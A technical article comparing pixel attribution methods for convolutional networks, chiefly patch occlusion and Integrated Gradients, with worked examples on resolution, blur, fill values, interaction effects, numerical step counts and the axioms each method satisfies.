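# Pixel-level attribution and occlusion maps for convolutional networks: resolution and faithfulness

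## Attribution maps and what is asked of them

An attribution map is an array the size of an input image that gives each pixel a number for its contribution to one output of a neural network. Researchers colour the array as a heatmap and lay it over the image to see which parts the network relied on. In *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles*, Sun, Bobra and colleagues (2022) made such maps with a method called Integrated Gradients. They called them "better in terms of resolution and interpretability" than the occlusion maps of an earlier flare study, which were made by covering patches of the image and measuring how much the output fell. Whether that is right, for flares or for images generally, depends on what resolution and interpretability mean for such a map and how they can be measured.

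### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs one number for each class. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel. A magnetogram, an image of the magnetic field on the Sun's surface, has one, whose sign gives the direction of the field.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a typical convolutional network, which they trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each an array of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels, which move across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products, so a filter whose weights resemble a diagonal edge produces a large sum where the image has such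 an edge. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative sums to zero. The grid of one filter's responses across the whole image is called a feature map.

Pooling shrinks the feature maps. In this network it keeps only the largest response in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two, and discards the others along with the exact position of the largest. This leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 responses. Later layers apply new filters and shrink the maps further, until 256 maps of 6 by 6 responses remain. Filters that move in steps of two can also do the shrinking. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) replaced pooling with such filters, and the error of their best small network on a standard set of small photographs fell from 9.74 to 9.08 percent.

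A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it, and it widens with every layer. A first-layer response depends on a patch 7 pixels wide. Neighbouring responses lie 2 pixels apart, so a value pooled from three of them across depends on 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. Pooled values lie 4 pixels apart, so a 5 by 5 filter applied to them covers 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels. The last maps are 6 by 6, with one position for roughly every 37 pixels of image width, and each position depends on a much wider patch. A single pixel contributes only a few terms to sums of 147 terms (7 by 7 pixels in three colours), and the effect of the next ReLU or pooling step on those sums depends on the pixel's neighbours.

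The final layers combine the 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 remaining values into one number per class, the class score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total over all classes. "Score" can mean the output before or after this step, and the choice affects the map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the value before softmax, because the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall. For example, if the only classes are dog, with a score of 3, and cat, with a score of 1, the probability of dog is 0.88. If the cat score falls to 0, the probability of dog rises to 0.95, though the dog score has not changed. A map of the probability therefore mixes evidence for the dog with evidence against the cat.

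### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount and all others stay fixed. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, delivers the gradients for all pixels in a single backward pass through the layers. Together they give a straight-line approximation of the network around one image x₀:

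S(x₀ + d) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the change in pixel i and wᵢ is the gradient at that pixel. The approximation holds only for small changes. Simonyan and his co-authors mapped the absolute value of the gradient to show which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most.

That is a map of sensitivity. Someone who wants to know why the network gave this image a high score is usually after something else, namely how much each pixel contributed compared with an image in which the thing it shows is absent. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with an example about money. Suppose the capital C that a person will have in ten years depends on two investments:

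C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second investment. Suppose the person put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The first then contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. The second investment ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct. Sensitivity is the right quantity for deciding where to put the next dollar, or for finding the smallest change to a picture that makes a network misclassify it. Contribution is the right quantity for explaining how much of the final capital came from each investment.

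In this linear case, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives the exact contribution. Networks are not linear, so this shortcut can fail badly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens out. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the function by 0.993. But the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient times x is also 0.034, and the input that produced the whole increase gets almost no credit for it. The same happens in a network when the evidence in an image is already so strong that a little more or less of it makes no difference.

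Measuring a pixel's contribution requires choosing a replacement that represents its absence. The replacement could be a black, grey or blurred pixel, and different choices can produce different maps.

### How the main kinds of map work

Occlusion and gradient-path methods are both used to estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's score. Occlusion replaces a patch of the image with a fill value such as grey and records how far the score falls. Gradient-path methods start from a baseline image that represents missing content, change it step by step into the input, and add up the gradients along the way. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line between the two images.

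In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) define a method of the same name that works on a coarser grid. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. They found that the resulting maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took a small fraction of the time to compute.

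Deconvolution and guided backpropagation do go all the way back to the pixels, but with an altered gradient. Deconvolution, in the form that Zeiler and Fergus gave it, runs a signal backward from a chosen unit to the image and sets the signal to zero at every ReLU where it is negative. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and his co-authors introduced to get sharper pictures, sets it to zero wherever either the signal or the original input to the ReLU is negative. Simonyan and his co-authors showed that deconvolution matches the ordinary gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs. A made-up case with four units shows the three rules side by side:

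| Input to the ReLU | Signal arriving from above | Ordinary gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit in the third row was active and lowered the class score. Both altered rules discard this information, which the ordinary gradient preserves. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither rule computes a true gradient.

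### Resolution, plausibility and faithfulness

"Resolution" in the flare study's assessment could mean the number of values in a map or how much detail those values show correctly. "Interpretability" could mean that the map makes sense to a solar physicist or that it accurately describes the network. A map can have some of these four qualities and lack others.

A map's grid resolution is the number of separate values it contains. A Grad-CAM map for a common photograph classifier has 14 by 14 values, or 196. The Integrated Gradients maps of Sun and colleagues have 128 by 128, or 16,384, one for each input pixel. Enlarging a map for display makes it smoother but does not increase its grid resolution.

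Effective resolution is the smallest distance at which a map correctly separates two things the network uses. It can be much coarser than the map's grid. Ancona and colleagues observed that gradient-based maps vary more from pixel to pixel than occlusion maps do, and people often smooth gradient-based maps before reading them. Sun and colleagues drew contours on theirs after smoothing with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. That smoothing merges two equal, isolated peaks into one if they are less than 6 pixels apart. Checking whether the unsmoothed map separated them correctly is harder because it requires knowing from another source what the network used.

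Plausibility is agreement with what a human expert expects. It is the easiest of the four to judge by eye, but Ancona and colleagues warn that judging by eye favors methods whose maps match the viewer's expectations over methods that may follow the network more closely. Plausibility can also be measured numerically. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) examines a network that estimates the pulse from video of a face. The study enlarges its maps to 128 by 128 pixels from grids as small as 4 by 4 and computes the share of the attribution that falls on skin. It rightly keeps that figure separate from its measure of faithfulness, because a network may well use something other than skin.

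Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network actually relies on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, sets a strict requirement that an explanation pick out all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. An odd-looking map is not enough to show whether a method meets this requirement. In Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network correctly labels a photograph of a dog beside a book as a greyhound, with a probability of 35 percent, but Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Either the map is wrong or the network relied on the book, and we cannot tell which from the picture alone.

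Guided backpropagation maps can be sharp and still unfaithful to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained photograph classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, which destroyed what it had learned. Ordinary gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network. Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed a related problem in a photograph of a cat and a dog, for which guided backpropagation gave nearly identical fine-grained maps for both animals. Such maps are of little use for finding out what a particular network learned.

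The opposite case, coarse but faithful, occurs in networks that average each of their last feature maps over all positions and then add up the averages with one weight per map. Selvaraju and colleagues write out the arithmetic for class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. If A is the response of feature map k at position (i, j), w its weight for the class and Z the number of positions, then the score is

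S = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖ Aᵢⱼₖ)

The bracket on the right is the value of the map at one position. On a 14 by 14 grid, the score is exactly the average of the 196 values, so setting all responses at one position to zero lowers the score by that position's value divided by 196. Each position has a wide receptive field, and the map does not show which pixels inside it mattered. Grad-CAM extends the method to networks with other final layers, where the exact sum does not hold in general. Sarpong and Commey point out that Grad-CAM averages gradients and removes negative values, which can produce maps that misrepresent the prediction.

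## Occlusion maps and the effect of patch size

Zeiler and Fergus introduced patch occlusion to check whether their classifier recognised the object in an image or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct breed fell sharply when a grey square hid the dog's face. The most probable label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left a ball in view.

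Their photograph of a car shows why they measured the output as well as the network's internal responses. The strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. The classifier combines many feature maps, so the one with the strongest response may not affect the result most.

### The procedure and its cost

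An occlusion map with a square patch takes six steps:

1. Run the network on the intact image and note the score.
2. Choose a patch width p, a fill value and a step s, all in pixels except the fill value.
3. Place the patch in one corner of the image, replace the pixels beneath it with the fill value and run the network again.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one. The result is the fall in score for that position.
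5. Move the patch by s pixels and repeat until it has visited every position.
6. Turn the falls into a map, either by writing each one at the centre of its patch or by giving each pixel the average over all the patches that covered it.

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability at each position of the square, so low values on their maps mark the important regions. Selvaraju and colleagues plotted the change in score at each location and padded the image with zeros to get a full-size map. Covering some regions raised the score, and they suggest that these regions may contain evidence for a different class.

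A square patch p pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time has (N − p)/s + 1 positions along each side of an N by N image. A patch 100 pixels wide, the size used for the earlier solar occlusion maps, has 157 positions along each side of a 256 by 256 image if it moves one pixel at a time. The map then requires 157 × 157 = 24,649 forward passes, plus one for the intact image. A step of 12 pixels reduces the number of patch positions to 14 × 14 = 196, while a single-pixel patch with a step of one pixel raises it to 65,536. A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass whatever the size of the image.

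The step determines the grid resolution. At one pixel per step, the map has 24,649 values, more than the 16,384 in the flare study's Integrated Gradients maps. But each value describes a square 100 pixels wide, and neighbouring squares share 99 percent of their pixels. A smaller step therefore adds values to the map without locating the evidence more precisely.

### How the patch blurs the map

A linear model shows exactly what the patch does to the map, because there the true contribution of each pixel is known. Let the score be

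S(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

and let the fill value be zero. The contribution of pixel i is cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. Ancona and colleagues prove that Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients and the other methods they compare all give this value in a linear model with a zero baseline. Covering a patch P sets its pixels to zero and removes their terms from the sum, so the fall in score is

S(x) − S(x with P covered) = Σ cᵢ over all pixels i in P

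If we record each fall in score at the centre of its patch, every point on the map holds the sum of the true contributions in the p by p square around it. Apart from a constant factor, this is the contribution map after a box blur, which replaces each value with the average of a square neighbourhood. If a single pixel produces the whole score, a 100-pixel patch turns it into a uniform square 100 pixels wide, with no peak to show where the pixel is.

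Averaging over all the patches that cover a pixel blurs the map a second time. In one dimension, p patches cover pixel i when the step is one pixel. The contribution of pixel j enters the average once for every patch that covers both i and j. There are p − |i − j| such patches if the two are less than p apart, and none otherwise. The map value is therefore

A(i) = Σⱼ cⱼ (p − |i − j|) / p, over all j with |i − j| < p

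The weights form a triangle. For p = 100, they fall from 1 at the pixel itself to 0.01 at a distance of 99 pixels, so the triangle is 199 pixels wide at its base and 100 at half its height. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical weights multiply. A single contributing pixel now produces a peak in the right place, but its credit also spreads almost 100 pixels in every direction. The weights change near the border because fewer patches cover the outer pixels, and only one covers a corner pixel.

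Subtracting the score drops at neighbouring patch positions can remove much of this blur in a linear model. When the patch moves one pixel to the right, it covers one new column of pixels and uncovers another, so the difference between the two drops equals the difference between the two columns' contributions. This calculation fails in a network whose response to a column depends on what else the patch hides. It is also unnecessary in a linear model, because covering one pixel at a time gives the exact answer.

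### Two sources closer together than the patch is wide

The blur can also produce a maximum at pixels the network doesn't use. Suppose that only pixels 200 and 260 affect the score in a single row of pixels, far from the borders. The score is 2 when both are present and 0 when neither is. The patch is 100 pixels wide, moves one pixel at a time and replaces what it covers with zero.

Now choose any pixel from 200 to 260. Of the 100 patches that cover it, exactly 40 cover both sources and the other 60 cover just one. The mixture is the same at every pixel in this range, so the averaged map has to be flat from one source to the other. Its height depends on how the network combines the sources:

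| How the sources combine | Fall when the patch covers one | Fall when it covers both | Map from pixel 200 to 260 | Map at pixels 150 and 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add, 1 each | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| The network needs both | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

For example, the first map value is (60 × 1 + 40 × 2)/100 = 1.4. In every row, the flat stretch is also the map's maximum. Pixel 230, which the network ignores, gets the same value as the two pixels that supply all the evidence.

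Recording each drop in the score at the centre of its patch does not help. If the two sources' contributions add, the map reaches 2 in the middle of the gap but only 1 at the sources. If either source is sufficient, the map is 2 in the middle and 0 at both sources. If both are necessary, it is 2 at the sources, throughout the gap and for about 50 pixels beyond it on each side.

When the sources are further apart than the patch is wide, the map separates them in two of the cases. At a distance of 120 pixels, the averaged map for sources that add is 1 at each source and dips to 0.8 halfway between them. When both sources are required, it dips from 2 to 1.6. When either source is enough, the map is blank, because no patch can cover both and so the score never falls. For two equal sources, the effective resolution of patch occlusion is therefore about one patch width at best.

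Unequal sources are harder to separate. If their contributions add and they lie less than a patch width apart, the averaged map rises steadily from the weaker source to the stronger, so the weaker one has no peak of its own. Opposite contributions largely cancel. For example, when contributions of +1 and −1 are 10 pixels apart, the averaged map shows +0.1 and −0.1 at the two sources.

### Interactions within and beyond the patch

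Real networks combine thousands of pixels in mixtures of these three ways. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give a general formula for what a patch's score then contains. They split the network's score into parts:

S(x) = S(b) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ J(G), with the last sum over all groups G of two or more pixels

Here b is the image with every pixel at its fill value. The independent effect ψ(i) is what pixel i adds on its own. The interaction effect J(G) is what the group G adds only when all its pixels are present.

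One example is a network that scores a scene as a study room by the formula 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the score is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2.

Covering any one of the three objects removes the whole interaction, so occluding them one at a time gives 5 to the book, 2 to the desk and 2 to the lamp. These add up to 9, but the score is only 5. Patches add another error, because a patch's score includes the independent effects of all its pixels and every interaction with at least one member under the patch. If a patch covers the lamp and some blank wall beside it, the score falls by 2, and each wall pixel under the patch is assigned 2, even though the wall is not in the formula.

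Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should credit an interaction only to the pixels that take part in it, and that the shares should add up to the size of the interaction. Occlusion-1 meets only the first requirement, because it credits the full interaction to each of those pixels, and patch occlusion meets neither.

The two-source example fits the same formula. When the sources add, each has an independent effect of 1 and there is no interaction. When the network requires both, the independent effects are zero and the interaction is 2. When either is enough, each has an independent effect of 2 and the interaction is −2, so the total is still 2. In this last case, covering one source removes both its independent effect of 2 and the interaction of −2, so the score does not change.

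The formula comes from a Taylor series, which requires a smooth function, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Deng and colleagues tested it on a small network with smooth units, trained on handwritten digits. For patches of 2 by 2 pixels, the predicted attributions differed from the measured ones by 2.36 percent on average. That was a gentle test, because their fill values differed from the original pixels only by random noise. The argument about patches does not depend on the series, however. Deng and colleagues show that the interaction effect equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that needs only the network's outputs on masked images. For two pixels it is

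S(both present) − S(only the first) − S(only the second) + S(neither)

This can be computed for any network, smooth or not, and the dividends of all groups always add up to the score in the same way.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, seems to disagree because it uses a different starting point. In its account, the patch score contains only interactions among pixels inside the patch. It expands the score around the intact image, where the desk and the book are already in place, so the drop of 2 from removing the lamp counts as the lamp's own effect. The later paper starts from the empty scene, where the same 2 is an interaction. The measured drop is the same, and in both papers every pixel in the patch receives credit that belongs to its neighbours.

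### Patch sizes in practice

The appendix to the Grad-CAM paper compares masks 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Selvaraju and colleagues settled on 35 as "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance", which is a judgement about how the maps look. The blur produces the smooth appearance, so a smooth region is not evidence that the network used all of it.

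They also tested the faithfulness of other maps by comparing them with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was low for both Grad-CAM (0.254) and guided backpropagation (0.168). A different patch size would have produced different occlusion maps and perhaps different correlations.

Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes and found that the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Small squares may leave enough evidence visible for the network to recognise the subject, so that covering any one part hardly changes the score. Alternatively, large squares may blur scattered responses into a single blob the size of the subject. The maps alone do not show which explanation applies.

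Comparing patch sizes numerically can help to distinguish duplicate evidence from interactions between parts of the image. The test covers a 100 by 100 square, then covers each of its twenty-five 20 by 20 tiles in turn and adds up the falls in the score. If the tiles contribute independently, this total equals the fall for the large square. If the tiles contain duplicate evidence, the large square produces a bigger fall than the total, because only it removes all the copies. If the network needs several tiles at once, the total is bigger, because covering any one of those tiles destroys the same interaction, and the loss is counted each time. These opposite effects can cancel, so agreement does not prove that the model is linear, but a large disagreement does prove that a map made with one patch size leaves something out.

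A small patch locates evidence more precisely than a large one, but it can miss evidence that appears twice in the image because it may cover only one copy. A large patch is more likely to cover both copies, but the map doesn't show where in the patch they were.

### What goes under the patch

The fill value affects the result even in a linear model. Covering pixel i with the value v lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − v), so a pixel that already has the value v gets zero attribution, however large its weight wᵢ.

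In experiments on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues scaled the images so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, and their Occlusion-1 "removed" a pixel by replacing it with 0. Removing a background pixel therefore turned it grey, halfway between the background and the strokes. Filling with −1 would have given every background pixel a score of zero, even where the empty space in the middle of a ring helps to identify the digit 0. As they point out, any fill value is also a value that a real pixel could have, so the network cannot distinguish a missing pixel from a genuine one.

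A uniform square also introduces straight edges and corners that the photograph did not contain. The score may fall because the square hid useful evidence, or because the network responds unpredictably to an image unlike any in its training data. A single occlusion map does not separate these two causes. The same problem affects tests that evaluate attribution maps by removing pixels.

One remedy is to fill the patch with plausible content. Prediction difference analysis, developed by Zintgraf and colleagues, estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings and averages the result over many possible fillings. Sarpong and Commey note that this requires a model of how the pixels depend on one another. Ancona and colleagues estimate that the method can take up to hours for a single image, and they judged it only marginally better than using a fixed fill value. FIDO-CA, a later method by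 Chang and colleagues, fills in the missing pixels with a generative model.

Realistic fillings also change what the map measures. A generator given most of a dog's face may redraw the missing ear, in which case the score stays high even if the network relied on the ear. The map then shows which parts of the image supply information that the rest does not, while a map made with grey squares comes closer to showing which pixels are needed to keep the score high. Two occlusion maps of the same image can therefore disagree just because they use different fillings.

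### Why researchers still use occlusion

Each number in an occlusion map is how much the network's score falls when a patch is covered with a chosen fill value, such as grey. Anyone with access to the network can repeat the measurement. Ancona and colleagues contrast this with methods that pass signals backward through the network, whose values are hard to relate directly to any change in the output. The number is correct for the whole patch and the chosen fill value. The errors described above arise when someone reads it as a property of the single pixels inside the patch.

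Occlusion also needs no gradients or access to the network's weights, so it works on models that run on someone else's server and on models that have no gradient, such as decision trees. Two networks that compute the same function get the same occlusion map, even if their layers differ.

Apart from blur, occlusion's main limitation is that it tests each patch in only one context. Sarpong and Commey describe the fall in score as the patch's contribution to an otherwise complete image. This measure ignores every other combination of visible and hidden pixels, so small patches miss duplicate evidence.

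RISE, a method by Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many random parts of the image at once. Each pixel's value is roughly the average score over the masks that left it visible. In the two-source example, with masks that hide each pixel independently half the time, an unused pixel averages 1 if the sources add, 0.5 if the network needs both and 1.5 if either is enough. Each source averages 0.5 higher in all three cases. In principle, random masks can therefore both separate the sources and detect duplicates.

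Masking pixels individually makes the map noisier and the masked images even less natural. In a real photograph, the effect of one pixel is tiny compared with the variation from hiding half of the others, so the average settles only after a very large number of masks. Hiding blocks of pixels reduces the noise, but all the pixels in a block are then hidden or shown together, so the map is again blurred at the scale of the block. Superpixels, irregular regions of similar colour, follow the outlines of objects better than squares do, but a method that hides whole superpixels still gives each region a single value.

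Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations method, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, optimises a mask instead of sliding a fixed one across the image. It adjusts the mask to lower the score as much as possible while hiding little of the image, and it penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The strength of that penalty limits how fine the mask can be, so the user still has to choose a level of detail before seeing the map.

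## Integrated Gradients step by step

Integrated Gradients needs no patch size, because it changes the whole baseline image into the input instead of covering one part of the image at a time. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of pixel i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + a(x − b)) da

Here x is the input, b is the baseline and S is the score. As a goes from 0 to 1, the image b + a(x − b) changes in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the image at a = 0.3 is the photograph at 30 percent of its brightness. The expression ∂S/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to pixel i in the image at a given a, and the integral is the average of this gradient over the line.

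The attribution is therefore the pixel's total change multiplied by its average gradient. If a pixel rises from 0 to 0.8 and its average gradient is 0.5, its attribution is 0.4, in the same units as the score. A pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero, which is one reason the choice of baseline matters.

### Why the attributions add up to the score

Write γ(a) for the image b + a(x − b). The chain rule gives the first line below, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the second:

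dS(γ(a))/da = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂S/∂xᵢ (γ(a))

S(x) − S(b) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the difference between the model's score at the input and its score at the baseline, a property called completeness. The proof requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. A ReLU has a kink at zero, which does not affect the proof if the line crosses kinks only at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example in which the line runs along a kink. For S = max(x₁, x₂), every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a tie, so neither partial derivative exists there and Integrated Gradients is undefined.

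Completeness also fixes the sum of the attributions, so an upper limit on the score can distort each input's share. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, applied to x₁ + x₂. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the output can rise only from 0.5 to 1. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets the whole 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, so x₁'s attribution halves even though its value doubles. Shrikumar and her co-authors avoid this by explaining the value before the sigmoid or softmax.

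### Two small functions worked by hand

The function S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) rises until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 and then stays flat. The score is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). Setting either x₁ or x₂ to 1 is enough to produce a score of 1.

At (1, 1) the function is flat, so both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the score at 1, because the other input is still 1. Occlusion-1 therefore gives 0 to each input, although setting both to 0 lowers the score by 1. On the line from baseline to input, both inputs equal a, and the score is 2a up to a = 0.5 and 1 after that. Each gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 to each input.

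The function S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has the opposite shape. It stays at 0 until the sum reaches 1, so it needs both inputs. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, and Occlusion-1 gives 1 to each, which adds up to twice the score. On the line, the gradients are 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, and Integrated Gradients again gives 0.5 to each. The table adds a plain average for comparison:

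| Score | Gradient at (1, 1) | Occlusion-1 | Fall when both are removed | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 | 0.5 each |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0 each | 0 each | 1 | 0.5 each |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 each | 1 each | 1 | 0.5 each |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, Occlusion-1 gives the effect of removing one input while the other stays, and Integrated Gradients divides the whole rise in the score between the inputs. Only Integrated Gradients finds the evidence in the flat case, and only it avoids counting the score twice when both inputs are necessary. But it gives the same result in all three rows, so its map, unlike Occlusion-1's, cannot show whether two pixels duplicate each other, depend on each other or simply add.

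The same arithmetic applies to the two sources at pixels 200 and 260 that patch occlusion merged into a flat stretch. If the score is twice one of these three functions of the two sources, Integrated Gradients gives 1 to each source and 0 to pixel 230, which doesn't affect the score. Its attributions also sum to the study-room score, 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients splits a product among its factors in proportion to their powers. The book therefore gets 3 + 2/3, and the desk and the lamp get 2/3 each. The total is 5, whereas the Occlusion-1 attributions totaled 9.

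Flat regions like the one in the first function also occur in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, tracks the internal responses of Inception, a photograph classifier, as 30 photographs brighten from black. In the deepest layer it examines, which has 50,176 units, the pattern of responses hardly changes once a passes 0.6. Beyond that point, its cosine distance to the final pattern stays below 0.01, where cosine distance measures how much two lists of numbers differ in direction. A gradient taken only at the finished image is therefore measured in this flat region.

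### How many steps the sum needs

For most networks the integral has no usable formula, so software replaces it with a sum over m points on the line:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ten steps give each input 0.4 instead of 0.5 if the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0. The attributions sum to 0.8, 0.2 short of the score. With 50 steps, each input gets 0.48 and the gap shrinks to 0.04.

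Checking the completeness gap takes little compute, because it requires only the scores of the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the gap within 5 percent, and they advise adding steps until it is that small. For a translation network, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. The software library Captum uses 50 steps by default, according to its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*. It can also return the gap along with the map.

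Fifty steps can be far too few. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) reports the gap for InceptionV3, a later version of Inception, on about 40,000 photographs that it classifies correctly. As a share of the change in score, the average gap with evenly spaced points was 71 percent at 16 steps, 37 percent at 32, 17 percent at 64 and 6.6 percent at 128. The gradients change fastest near a = 0.1, where the darkened photograph first becomes recognisable to the network, and 16 even steps put only one or two points there. Placing the 16 points where the gradients change most reduced the gap to 40 percent. At 128 steps, this placement made almost no difference.

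Other networks need far fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses the same kind of integral from a black baseline to divide the change in a network's output among 16,384 internal pathways. On 1,012 images, its gap was below 1 percent even at the smallest number of steps. The number of steps from one study is therefore no guide for another network, and reporting the gap gives better evidence than reporting only the number of steps.

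Pixel attributions can be wrong even when the gap is small, because errors of opposite sign cancel. For S = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A ten-step approximation gives 1.1 and −1.1. Each is off by 10 percent, yet the gap is zero. As Swain and Singhi note, the gap is only a lower bound on the total error.

The integral can be computed exactly for networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear parts, because their gradient is constant on each of many short segments of the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find these segments and sum their contributions. They report that the usual approximations were off by 25 to 45 percent. Swain and Singhi put the number of gradient computations this requires at about 14,000 per image for a large model.

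Integrated Gradients needs only one gradient for a ReLU network without additive constants when the baseline is zero. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, credit this result to Hesse and colleagues. Scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. In the two functions worked above, the constant 1 makes the gradient change halfway.

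Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, the same as a plain gradient map. A 50-step map of a 256 by 256 image therefore takes 50 passes in each direction, compared with 65,536 forward passes for Occlusion-1. Patch occlusion with a coarse stride needs only a few hundred forward passes, so Integrated Gradients has no clear computational advantage over it, but it does produce one value per pixel.

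### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and his co-authors defend their method with axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, because they found no experiment that could separate a faulty map from a faulty network. The table compares four methods on these properties, with the fill value equal to the baseline and patch occlusion averaged over all the patches that cover a pixel:

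| Property | Requirement | Gradient | Patch occlusion | Occlusion-1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one pixel and in score, that pixel gets a nonzero value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the score gets zero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
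| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of scores is the weighted sum of their maps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable pixels with equal values and equal baselines get equal attributions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to S(x) − S(b) | No | No | No | Yes |

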